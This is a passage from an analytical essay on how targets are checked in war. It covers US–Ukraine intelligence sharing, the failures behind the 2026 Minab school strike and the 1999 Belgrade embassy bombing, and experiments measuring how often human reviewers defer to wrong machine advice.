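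The published reports don't say how often the Americans refused, or why, but the reasons matter. If the analysts doubted that a building was an ammunition store, the Ukrainians should have held back their other weapons too. If a satellite hadn't passed over in time, they could have sent a drone to look. If the Americans gave no reason, the Ukrainians might well mistake a warning that the target might be misidentified for a political objection, and attack with a weapon that needed no American help. The coalition had a similar weakness at Hawija, where one ally declined the strike because of the intelligence and Dutch aircraft carried it out.

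### The Moskva and other disagreements

In mid-April 2022, American and Ukrainian naval officers were on a routine call to share intelligence about the Black Sea. In Jones's account, the Americans identified one of the ships as the Moskva, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. The Ukrainians acknowledged this, ended the call, and soon afterwards sank the ship with missiles. According to the Kyiv Independent's summary of the same New York Times report, the Americans noticed on radar that the ship was already sinking. Jones's version is more plausible because the Ukrainians reportedly replied "Thanks a lot", which makes more sense if the information was still useful to them.

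The identification was right and the ship was a lawful target, but American officials were angry and alarmed because Ukraine hadn't told them it planned to attack. The Americans had treated the ship's identity as background information, and the Ukrainians used it for a strike. If the Americans had named the wrong ship, nobody would have given the identification the extra scrutiny a planned attack deserves, because the people who identified the ship didn't know about the plan.

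Ukraine also held back its wider operational plans until the summer of 2022, fearing that the Americans would see its weaknesses and lose interest in supporting it. Reviewers who don't know the time of an attack or the weapon to be used can't warn that a market next door will be open then. The Spectator reports that Ukrainian commanders sometimes resented the advice from Wiesbaden and did not follow it. From November 2022 they depended on it less, because Ukraine's own intelligence had improved. By then a permanent organisation, the Security Assistance Group-Ukraine, had replaced Task Force Dragon. It grew to 430 people from the United States and other allies.

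### How each side can rely on the other

Suppose the seed merchant's warehouse is in a Russian-occupied town. Analysts in Wiesbaden see trucks backing up to it, mistake it for an ammunition store and send its coordinates with a high priority. The Ukrainian officer who receives them can't see the pictures, and could reasonably assume that a country with America's satellites had established what the building was. The analysts could just as reasonably assume that the Ukrainians would recognise a seed warehouse, since they know the region and may be able to telephone someone in the town.

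The same misunderstanding can arise when the request starts in Ukraine. A drone crew reports an ammunition store, and the Americans return exact coordinates for the building. The Ukrainians may take this as agreement that the building is an ammunition store, when the Americans have confirmed only its location.

Two checks of this kind can be worse than one. To use invented numbers, suppose one careful reviewer working alone catches 80 of every 100 wrong labels, so 20 get through. If two reviewers each relax because the other is also checking, and each catches only half, 25 get through, even if their mistakes are unrelated. This can happen without either side being negligent.

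Marchant (2022), in *Intelligence Sharing and Ukraine*, argues that Ukraine has to verify the intelligence it receives, but that blaming only "the triggerman" for a mistake would be too simple. She points to Deir ez-Zor, where the first misidentification influenced everyone who worked on the strike afterwards. One of her other examples comes from NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia. The German air force had put a bridge at Varvarin on a list of possible targets, and American F-16s later bombed it, killing ten civilians. A German court described the listing as a "temporary and abstract assessment". Those who receive such a list can easily read it as a finding, even if the people who wrote it may think of it as the court did.

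In the same campaign, pilots attacking a convoy near Djakovica began to doubt that it was military. A surveillance aircraft went to check and the attack stopped, but the strikes had already killed dozens of civilians. Those pilots could see the convoy, whereas a HIMARS crew fires at coordinates tens of kilometres away and cannot see the target, so someone else has to raise any doubts.

Ukraine can verify a target without access to the American source if it has a separate source of its own. The attacks on Russian command posts are the best documented example. Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* quotes a New York Times report that the United States supplied the locations of mobile headquarters, and that Ukraine combined these with its own intercepts showing that senior officers were there. An intercepted conversation among Russian officers is strong evidence that a building is a headquarters,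 and it doesn't depend on the satellite picture that first drew attention to the building.

Information can also go out of date between the check and the shot. In March 2022, American agencies got intelligence to Ukraine within 30 minutes to an hour of receiving it, but command posts like that of Russia's 58th Combined Arms Army moved often. When that post moved after an attack near Kherson, the Ukrainians were able to hit it again because the Americans had kept watching and tracked it to its new site.

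Jones doesn't say how many of the locations from Wiesbaden were wrong, so it's impossible to calculate what share of the errors was caught. The error rate may well have been low for the best-known targets, because a warship or a regular army's column of armoured vehicles is much easier to identify than armed men without uniforms in eastern Syria. Buildings in occupied towns are harder, and Ukrainian and American investigators can't visit them to find out who was inside.

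### Ukraine's own detection

Ukraine finds many targets without an ally's help. Khomenko reports in *How a Crowdfunded Ukrainian Satellite Became a Nightmare for Russia's War Machine* that the country's military intelligence agency has received more than 5,900 radar images through a crowdfunded satellite project since September 2022, and has used them in strikes on occupied territory and inside Russia. Radar works at night and through cloud. It is good at finding a row of vehicles, but much less useful for working out who uses a building.

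Drones provide a closer look. Ukrainian forces share reports from drones, satellites, other sensors and soldiers on a digital map called Delta. Recognition software can mark vehicles in drone video, much as Maven's detection models do, and an analyst can check the mark against the footage before anyone acts on it. Ukraine owns the camera, the map and the guns, so it has less reason to hide the source from its gunners, who can ask for the video or send another drone. But a gunner who sees only a symbol on the map is in nearly the same position as one who receives coordinates from Wiesbaden.

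Camouflage and civilian vehicles cause different kinds of error. If a net over a tank leads the software to miss it, Ukraine loses a target but no civilian is put at risk. Mistakes about vans are more dangerous because soldiers and civilians both drive them and, as at Barisha, a correct label doesn't establish who is inside. Even the label "tank" may not show which side the vehicle belongs to, since both armies use Soviet-designed models. The analyst needs to know where the vehicle came from and what the people around it are doing, and may need to watch for some time to find out.

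Terminal guidance software steers an attack drone in the last stretch of its flight. The pilot chooses a target on the drone's camera feed, and the software on board then tracks it and steers the drone towards it. The drone can therefore still hit the target if jamming or terrain cuts the radio link.

Here the pilot both reviews the target and fires. The pilot can't wrongly assume that a distant colleague has checked the target, but there may be no second opinion, and the decision can depend on a few seconds of poor video. The tracking software can follow an object without identifying it, so if the pilot has mistaken a tractor for a military vehicle, better tracking makes the drone more likely to hit the tractor.

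After the pilot selects a target, it may be too late for anyone to stop the attack. If a civilian car pulls up beside the target, the pilot can break off only while the link still works, and terminal guidance exists mainly because the link often fails. A drone that searched for a new target by itself after losing contact would reduce human control further, because no person would have confirmed the object it hit.

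### When the ally stops sharing

An ally can stop checking targets for reasons unrelated to the targets themselves. The United States briefly cut off intelligence sharing in March 2025 during a diplomatic confrontation with Ukraine, according to Euronews' *Could the US cut Ukraine off from vital military intelligence again?* (2026). Entous's second investigation, published in December 2025, covers the unravelling of the partnership. He discusses it in CSIS's *Adam Entous on U.S.-Ukraine Relations in 2025* (2026).

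The next dispute was over Ukraine's attacks on Russian energy sites. In 2024 the Biden administration kept sharing intelligence while Ukraine struck oil refineries. In October 2026 the Trump administration warned Ukraine and its European allies that it might suspend both intelligence sharing and European purchases of American weapons for Kyiv (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Trump administration threatens to cut intelligence sharing and weapons sales to Ukraine*, 2026, citing CNN). Two days later the Washington Post reported a blunter threat to cut off all intelligence immediately if the refinery strikes continued (The New Voice of Ukraine, *U.S. threatens to halt intelligence sharing if Ukraine continues striking Russian refineries*, 2026).

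That week, *Ukrainian officials blame Pentagon for withholding life-saving intel from Kyiv* (Livingstone, 2026) reported Ukrainian officials as saying that some important intelligence appeared to have stopped. President Trump said that the United States was still sharing intelligence. On 18 October, *US resumes intelligence-sharing with Ukraine after pause, Zelenskiy says* (Reuters, 2026) quoted Ukraine's president as saying that the flow had been interrupted and then "de-blocked". This intelligence gave warning of incoming Russian ballistic missiles, so its interruption is not evidence that the Americans had also stopped confirming coordinates for Ukrainian strikes.

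If they did stop, Ukraine would have to either leave some rockets unfired or fire them on its own intelligence. The second option would be fairly safe for a target that Ukrainian drones could watch directly, but for a building far behind the front, it might remove the only outside check.

European allies could replace part of that check. British officers have worked on strikes in Crimea. The Baltic states' intelligence services agreed with the Americans early in the war to cover different areas of Ukraine, and contributed their own intercepted signals. But some of what European governments have passed to Kyiv came from American sources, with Washington's permission. If the Americans cut Kyiv off, those governments might not be free to keep passing it on, and would then have to rely on what their own satellites, aircraft and listening posts collect.

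## The Minab school strike and the check that may not have been made

In Ukraine, one government often checked a target and another fired at it. When a missile hit a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, the United States appears to have done both. Its analysts kept the record on the building, its commanders approved the target, and its navy almost certainly fired the missile. The Americans also had years to notice the mistake, because a wall had separated the school from a neighbouring naval base for about a decade.

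The strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. The bombing had already started elsewhere, and teachers were telephoning parents to ask them to collect their children. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* reports that Abdollah Karyanipak was waiting outside for his sons, aged seven and eight, when the first explosion threw him backwards, and that both boys died.

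Published totals of the dead range from 156 to 182. In March, Reuters (2026) quoted an Iranian ambassador as saying that 150 students had died, and Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gave a total of at least 165. The highest count, 168 children and 14 teachers, comes from Iranian state media, as cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The lowest and most recent count, 156 dead including 120 children, appears in O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). It is probably more accurate, because early counts often change as families and officials identify remains. Frankel's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) calls the Minab strike the deadliest reported in the war.

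The evidence points to US responsibility for the strike, though the US government hasn't accepted it and President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us." Eight munitions experts told the Post that a video showed a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting a building near the school, and neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. A preliminary military inquiry also found the United States at fault. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cites Bloomberg reporting that Pentagon staff knew this within hours.

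### A thousand targets in a day

American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to O'Connor. The first day's rate works out at one target every 86 seconds. American forces alone, under US Central Command, had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March.

Reviewers had more than 86 seconds for each target, since staff had listed many of them before the war. The Israeli military said the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" on those lists. By 11 March, Israel had struck 3,400 targets and the United States 5,500. If "thousands" meant 10,000 hours, and the lists covered all those targets, staff would have had only a little over an hour to find, describe and check each one.

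Formally vetting 1,000 targets would have meant 50 requests to the intelligence agencies at the usual batch size. The agencies could perhaps have handled that many over several months of planning, but not in the last week before a war. The Washington Post reports that planners added hundreds of locations in the final weeks, although it's unclear whether the school was one of them.

The time pressure came from the plan to hit so many targets at the start of the war, not from the target itself. The school was in a fixed building, and if it had been the naval facility that staff believed it was, it would still have been there the following week.

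### A school inside an old target

The school building was once part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) Navy. Satellite pictures that the Post and outside experts analysed show a wall around the school from 2015, and separate entrances by early 2016. An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. In 2022 more walls went up, separating a medical clinic from the buildings around it.

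The record on the site was partly right, which may have helped the error go uncorrected. Just Security notes that the same block still contains buildings that the IRGC Navy uses. An analyst who asked whether there was a naval base at this address would have found one, but would also have needed to check whether the base still included this particular building.

dolos, in *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, suggests how the two could have become confused. In this commentator's reconstruction, analysts gave the whole compound a single entry, and planners then chose aimpoints within it, including one on the future school. The aimpoint became part of a contingency plan for a war with Iran, and stayed there. This is a guess, but a reasonable one. A former senior defence official told the Post that he would be surprised if the site hadn't already been on a target list, as the United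 States had been planning for such a war for decades.

In March, people familiar with the strike still disagreed about what had gone wrong. One said that the building had been listed as a factory and approved as a target. Another said that an arms depot in the same area was on the target list, but didn't know whether the missile had missed the depot or officials had mistaken the school for it. Later reports mostly support the explanation that the building's description was outdated. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites the preliminary finding that Central Command had created the target's coordinates from old data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

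If that's correct, the missile went where its planners intended. Precise coordinates did not help because the error was about the building's function, like mistaking a seed warehouse for an ammunition store.

### The 2019 note and the target database

The official American record of such sites is the Modernized Integrated Database, or MIDB, which the DIA oversees. Each location has a "basic encyclopedia" number, and one agency is responsible for keeping the entry up to date. A person familiar with the process told the Post that for the Minab site this was probably either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff. If someone who knows the process can't say which, each organisation could easily have assumed that the other was updating the entry.

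The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes the database's problems, drawing on a Los Angeles Times investigation. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. In the mid-2010s, some of its target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. The DIA plans to replace MIDB with an automated system called MARS (the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System), but the replacement is years behind schedule.

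In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site at Minab had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to MIDB, so the note never reached the commanders who later approved the target. At least one other intelligence database also has no link to MIDB.

American intelligence had therefore collected the right information almost seven years before the strike. More drones or satellites wouldn't have helped much, because the missing step was moving a correction from one system to another. Officers at Deir ez-Zor had only hours to act on the analyst's doubt about the tank, but the Minab note had been available since 2019.

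MARS might have helped if its designers had connected it to the tool that held the note. It would then have contained two conflicting descriptions of one building, and somebody would have had to decide between them. That is much better than a single wrong description with no sign of doubt. But automatic updating can also spread mistakes, including to NATO's database, which draws on the American one.

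### Reviews that changed nothing

The Decoder reports that staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. In a July letter to the defence secretary, Senator Tim Kaine complained that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" despite the analyst's concerns. Kaine (2026) relied on press reports, so his letter doesn't independently confirm them. But "revalidated" may be apt, because a building recorded as being on an enemy naval base would pass validation every time if nobody checked whether it was still there.

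Each approval could also make the next reviewer less suspicious. If the reviewers all read the same entry, this was a shared-source error, with the reviews spread over several years rather than across several desks in one headquarters.

The age of the pictures explains only part of the failure. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, which dates it to around 2019 and exceeds even the five-year interval for rechecking target images in long-term planning. But by 2019 the school had had its own wall and entrances for about three years and the play area for about two, so if the report is accurate, even the old pictures contained signs that the description was wrong.

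Those signs may have been easy to miss. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that without an earlier photograph, reviewers had little reason to doubt that the area was military. That seems fair for the wall, since military compounds also have internal walls. A playground is harder to explain on a naval base, but an analyst checking hundreds of sites might not have questioned it.

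The building's use was easier to establish from evidence on the ground and online. The school had its own website, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Maps had marked the building as a school since at least 2013, according to visual investigations cited by ProPublica. Someone who knew none of the military history could have learned more about the building's use by searching for the location online than from the official database.

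### The warnings that commanders bypassed

The software staff used to develop targets also warned them when intelligence was old and needed rechecking. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved the targets anyway. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that two of them attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to provide targets for the start of the war. The sources said that bypassing the warnings directly contributed to the strike on the school.

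The New Arab also reports that analysts had been unable to update all the entries in time. Commanders could have postponed the strikes on unchecked targets, or had analysts start with the sites where a mistake would kill the most people. A building beside a playground would have ranked near the top of such a list, but someone would first have had to look at an image of it.

The warnings may have been less informative than they sound. An old entry can still be correct, and if much of the database is years out of date, commanders would see the warning constantly and would tend to stop paying attention to it. Neither Central Command nor CNN's sources have said how many of the targets carried one. If 50 did, ignoring the warnings was reckless, since analysts could have checked 50 buildings in a few days. If most of the list did, the commanders had to either delay much of the opening attack or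 accept this kind of risk many times over, though they might still have been wrong to accept it.

This is the reverse of automation bias, because people overrode software that had correctly signalled a problem. A warning that leads to no action can also make a process look safer than it is, because people can cite the alert as proof of a safeguard.

### Did anyone vet the target?

American commanders are allowed to skip the intelligence agencies' vetting vote. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the campaign, but that it's unclear whether it requested a vote. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping the vote for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. But three people who know the process told the Post that older targets may not have received updated vetting because of the campaign's speed and scale.

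Both accounts could be true. The agencies might have vetted the building years ago, when the description was newer or even correct. Central Command could then have treated it as a vetted target in 2026 because the approval was still on file, even though the building no longer served the same purpose.

A fresh vote would probably have had a decent chance of catching the error. The DIA might have checked its own database and concurred. But the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency would have had to judge the building's function from its own evidence, and both the pictures and the maps indicated a school. The National Security Agency might have noted an absence of military communications. A single nonconcur would at least have alerted the validating officer to the doubt.

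According to Albergotti, human reviewers normally look over planned targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new pictures for changes. Nobody has established whether anyone requested this for Minab. This order is strange because the software is best at finding small changes that people miss, yet reviewers request it only after they have noticed something. Running the software on every old entry first, then giving reviewers those where it finds changes, would make better use of both.

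If Central Command didn't request vetting, an obvious remedy would be to make vetting compulsory for old targets. If the agencies vetted the school in 2026 and approved it, another vote under the same rules would do little good, and it would be more urgent to require a source that doesn't depend on MIDB.

### What the software contributed

Two accounts of AI's role seem to contradict each other. In March, Albergotti reported that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed humans, saying that the thousands of people who study pictures and build target lists had missed the changes at the site or failed to record them. The military was using AI mostly for unknown or moving targets, while the base at Minab was a fixed target that had probably been on a list for years. Officials who spoke to The New York Times (2026) also blamed the strike on a human error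 common in wartime.

In September, Bloomberg published an investigation based on accounts from officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises the failures they described: outdated intelligence, misclassification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems.

The accounts are easier to reconcile if the software's possible roles are considered separately. It could have originally identified the school as a military site, but this is unlikely because the false description came from an older human record. It could have picked the building out of an existing list, ranked it and supplied coordinates. This is more plausible, as the Post reports that the Maven Smart System suggested targets, issued precise coordinates and prioritized targets by importance. *AI Plays Major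 Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who also said that the Pentagon used Maven to identify its top-priority targets. Or staff could have checked less because the platform's output looked complete. Albergotti's sources make a good case against the first possibility, but not against the other two.

It's therefore misleading to say that AI "found" a thousand targets on the first day if much of its work was sorting a list that people had written. Sorting can also make an old entry look new. A commander who sees a building with a high priority, exact coordinates and a suggested weapon might reasonably think that someone had examined it recently, when the software had only reorganised what was in the database. There's no public evidence that this happened at Minab, but it's the most natural way reliance on AI and an old human error could both have contributed to the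 strike.

Speed would matter even if the software's output misled nobody. With a slower system, Central Command might have struck fewer sites on the first day, and analysts would have had longer to check the rest. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) similarly argues that AI can amplify failures it didn't create. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) groups the school strike with two American attacks in Afghanistan, in 2015 and 2021, that killed civilians. The comparison shows that the military could make such mistakes without Maven, but it doesn't settle whether Maven makes them more frequent.

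In another incident in the same war, the military circulated an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and started planning a response. The report was false, and the military had used AI to produce it, according to Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. A better target database would have helped at Minab but would offer little protection against an invented claim, because someone has to trace such a claim to its source.

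AI could also have helped to prevent the Minab strike. Some targeting experts have proposed automatically comparing target lists with public services such as Google Maps and sending any conflict to a person for review. The comparison would raise false alarms, and an enemy could try to protect a base by labelling it a school online. But checking a false alarm would take an analyst a few minutes, and the analyst would still make the decision. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, "so they don't get them."

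### Fewer people to look for schools

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian deaths, and about 200 people eventually worked on it. Around 30 of them worked at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, and others joined the regional commands. In early 2025 the Trump administration began dismantling the programme. Former staff told ProPublica that about 90 percent of it is gone. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and the command refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign.

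These teams worked on what planners call the civilian environment. Before a campaign, they mapped where people lived and gathered, and checked and updated the no-strike list. After a strike went wrong, they helped investigate it and used the findings in training. Former staff said the preparatory work would have started months before the first attack on Iran under the old system.

A civilian-harm team starts with the places that nobody should hit, whereas a target developer starts with a military site and asks what to hit. The team might compile a list of schools from public maps without opening MIDB. If it had put the Minab school on the no-strike list, staff comparing that list with the target list would have found the building on both. The Pentagon hasn't said whether the school was on the no-strike list, which ProPublica calls a key question. If it was, someone failed to compare the lists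 or ignored the conflict.

The cuts may not have caused the strike. The faulty entry had gone uncorrected when the programme was at full strength, although the teams may have had no particular reason to examine Minab before the planning for Iran began. Ten people also couldn't have studied thousands of targets one by one. Some critics thought the programme duplicated protections already in the targeting process, and feared that extra oversight would make commanders hesitate.

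The Minab strike is weak evidence for the claim that the work cut had duplicated existing protections, because those protections failed there. The cuts probably reduced the chance of catching the mistake. They came shortly before the military needed to check more targets than it had in years, and they removed people whose job was to look for schools.

The shortage of targeting specialists goes back years. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. Counterterrorism staff often follow a few individuals for weeks, but a war against a state requires analysts to know about thousands of buildings, most of which nobody is watching.

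### Israel's part

Two Israeli officials told The Washington Post that the Americans hadn't cross-checked this target with the Israel Defense Forces or discussed it with them beforehand. Israel says it had no role in the strike, and a military spokesman said repeated checks had found no connection.

Israel may still have influenced the list. Two people familiar with the planning, one from each country, said many of the locations in the two countries' lists came from Israeli intelligence. It isn't clear whether any of that intelligence concerned Minab. Five people told the Post that both militaries also use Maven, but how much they use it for joint operations is unknown.

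Israel was in principle far better placed to review American targets than the Netherlands had been before Hawija, because it had extensive intelligence of its own on Iran and wouldn't have had to trust American descriptions. Nothing published so far indicates that the two countries had a procedure for checking each other's planned targets. If they only divided the targets between them, each depended on the other's vetting, and an American error could lead to a strike without any Israeli analyst seeing the target file.

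Any agreement between the two countries' records would also have been worthless if Israel had supplied the old description in the first place.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

An earlier disaster also showed that several reviews can fail when the databases are out of date. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. George Tenet, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), explained the mistake to the House intelligence committee that July.

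The CIA had meant to attack the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms-trading agency a few hundred metres away. Its officers knew the street address but not the coordinates, so they estimated the building's position by comparing house numbers on nearby parallel streets. This method can give a rough location but is far too imprecise for aiming a bomb, and the position they arrived at was the embassy's.

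Reviewers should have been able to catch this, but the targeting databases still had the embassy's address from before it moved in 1996. When military staff checked for protected buildings near the proposed target, they found no embassy. Tenet described part of this review as circular, because staff were checking the target against information from the original nomination. Some American officials knew where the embassy was, but nobody consulted them.

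One intelligence officer suspected that the building wasn't the arms agency's headquarters and telephoned colleagues about it, but didn't know that it was an embassy, and the strike went ahead. Similarly, the analyst who wrote the 2019 note about Minab had a correct suspicion but no reliable way to get it to the person making the decision.

The Belgrade and Minab strikes began with different errors. In Belgrade, the CIA identified a real military-related target but put it in the wrong place. At Minab, the location was apparently correct, but the description of the site was out of date. A better method of measuring coordinates would therefore have saved the embassy but not the school. In both cases, the building's current use was public, since diplomats visited the embassy and parents took their children to the school every morning.

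Tenet told the committee that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was stretched. His agency and the military promised improvements, including better lists of places not to hit. MIDB was already in use then, and 27 years later the military was still waiting for its replacement.

### The unpublished inquiry

Tenet testified about 11 weeks after the Belgrade bombing. O'Connor reported on 26 November 2026, almost nine months after the Minab strike, that the Pentagon still hadn't released its inquiry.

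A general from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted findings to the command in April, according to Cohen. An official told CNN that the command needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of mistakes. In May its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, called the investigation "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that more than two dozen senators demanded the findings in July. In October, Bloomberg reported that top officials intended to withhold them until after the midterm elections on 3 November.

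The military also left out a review that could have found similar errors. A battle damage assessment has up to three stages. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit the intended target, and staff finished them within a week. In the third, DIA analysts usually examine all the relevant pictures and other intelligence. By early July nobody had ordered this third stage. A US official said that the independent inquiry replaced it. CNN's sources said that both could have gone ahead together, and suggested that leaders feared another embarrassing report. In 2025 a DIA assessment had contradicted the president's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, and the agency's director lost his job.

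Central Command kept the witness interviews from officers who were still planning attacks. CNN's sources said that only a handful of people could see them, even though the information might have helped commanders avoid repeating the mistake. Secrecy can be reasonable while investigators are interviewing witnesses, and a public report might reveal how the military finds targets, but neither reason explains why the interviews were kept from those officers.

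That help would have been most valuable in March. One source said that officials knew within days how the error had happened: "It was obviously old info." Thousands of strikes followed that month, some presumably on sites whose entries were just as old. The Post reported that the military was rushing in analysts to vet targets as conditions changed, so it may have corrected some of the old entries. Central Command hasn't said how many entries those analysts checked or how many were wrong.

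## Experiments on whether reviewers catch a machine's mistakes

The strikes described so far don't provide a catch rate, because the forces involved haven't published how many wrong nominations their reviewers stopped. Researchers can measure one in experiments because they know the right answer to every picture they show. They can make a machine's advice wrong on purpose and count how many people follow it.

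How often people defer to a machine varies widely between experiments. In one, American officer cadets switched to a machine's wrong answer about 8 percent of the time. In another, when students and online volunteers disagreed with a machine that was guessing, they deferred to it about 60 percent of the time. The tasks and the ways of counting differed, but much of the gap probably comes from whether people had evidence to check the advice against.

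### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to decide.

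After each answer, most participants received a recommendation that the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and they could then change their answers. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right, so about half of it should have been wrong.

People changed 23 percent of their answers after receiving advice. That isn't an error rate, since a reviewer should switch when the advice is right. But advice this random would have contradicted people only about half the time, so if hardly anyone switched after the adviser agreed with them, they switched in nearly half of the disagreements.

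Participants with a little background in AI were the most likely to switch their answers after AI advice. The estimated chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent in the middle of the scale, and 16 percent at the top. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with the most AI background were better at telling good advice from bad. Nearly 70 percent of their switches that changed whether an answer was correct were improvements, compared with about half for those with little background.

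Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point (*What is Human in Judgment*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, in which participants could compare the aircraft's visible features with a guide.

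When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3 percent of the time, and the young public did so 18.2 percent of the time. These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and background and trust in AI. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the figures appear to include rounds in which a participant had already made the same mistake as the AI and had no reason to switch. If so, bad advice overturned a larger share of correct answers in both groups than these figures suggest.

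Kahn and colleagues do not claim to have proved that military training explains the cadets' results. The cadets were much better at the task to begin with, getting 77 percent of the practice rounds right against 52 percent for the public. They also took the test three years later than the public, after chatbots had become familiar. Statistical adjustment can reduce the effect of such differences but may not remove it.

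The cadets paid more attention than the young public to what the researchers told them about the adviser. They switched nearly twice as often when it had supposedly "undergone extensive testing and training" as when it was still being tested, while the young public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. The cadets' habit is sensible in real life, but it didn't help in the experiment because the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. An officer with the same habit would benefit from an accurate test report but would be badly misled by a supplier's exaggerated one.

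### A robot that guessed

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave people far less information. Participants saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for 650 milliseconds each, with a symbol on each picture marking enemies or civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory which symbol it had carried and how confident they were, then heard a robot's opinion. They could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile.

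The robot agreed with the participant in half of the 12 rounds and disagreed in the other half, regardless of who was right. It did not analyse the pictures. The researchers ran the experiment with 135 students, who met the robot in person or as a projection, and then with 423 American adults online.

| | Students | Online adults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
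| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The students were right about 72 percent of the time, so roughly 72 percent of the robot's objections must have been wrong. They still deferred to most of its objections. The robot had warned them that it could make mistakes, and the researchers had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, to make them take the task seriously.

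Still, participants had some reason to defer. They were unsure of their own memories, rated the robot as highly intelligent, and never learned who had been right. Those who reversed their answers had initially been less confident than those who kept them (about 49 against 66 on a scale of 100, among the students). Participants couldn't look at the symbol again once it had disappeared, much like the Patriot crews who had almost nothing outside the system to check it against.

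How often the two disagreed was evidence of how accurate they were. Suppose a person is right with probability *p* and a machine with probability *r*, on a question with two possible answers, and their errors are independent. They will agree with probability *pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*), which equals one half only if *p* or *r* is one half. So if they disagree half the time in the long run, at least one of them is doing no better than chance. Twelve rounds without feedback were too few for a participant to work out which, but a headquarters with thousands of recorded disagreements could find out by having someone investigate a sample of them.

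Holbrook and colleagues say that the task doesn't resemble real military target identification. Their experiment is better evidence of what people do when they are uncertain and can't check than of how often an analyst would mistake a warehouse for an ammunition store.

### Image analysts with an unreliable assistant

*The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023) studied people more like those who vet targets. Hood, of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, recruited 75 people with a background in analysing imagery, 47 of whom finished. They had about eight years' experience on average. Participants counted the four-door sedans in four blurry satellite pictures, with help from what they believed was an AI.

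The AI's counts were random numbers that averaged to the right answer across the whole group, but any single count could be far off. Half of the analysts saw only the AI's number. The others saw a dense table of statistics from six supposed models and had to work out which model fitted best before reading off its estimate.

Analysts who saw the table missed the true count by an average of 3.9 cars, compared with 6.1 for the others. But they didn't follow the AI's number significantly more or less closely. The table was also fake, so nobody could have used it to work out which cars were sedans. Working through it may have made people look harder at the picture or made the machine seem less authoritative, but we can't tell which from this experiment. Its 47 participants are also a small sample to base the design of a targeting system on.

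In a follow-up, 124 business analysts and editors looked for errors in written passages. Those who could choose between the simple and detailed displays did about as well with either one as those assigned the detailed display. Hood recommends offering the choice. However, 89 percent of the people given a choice finished the task, compared with only 45 percent of those not given one, so the results may partly reflect differences in who finished.

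### Does it help to know how often the aid is wrong?

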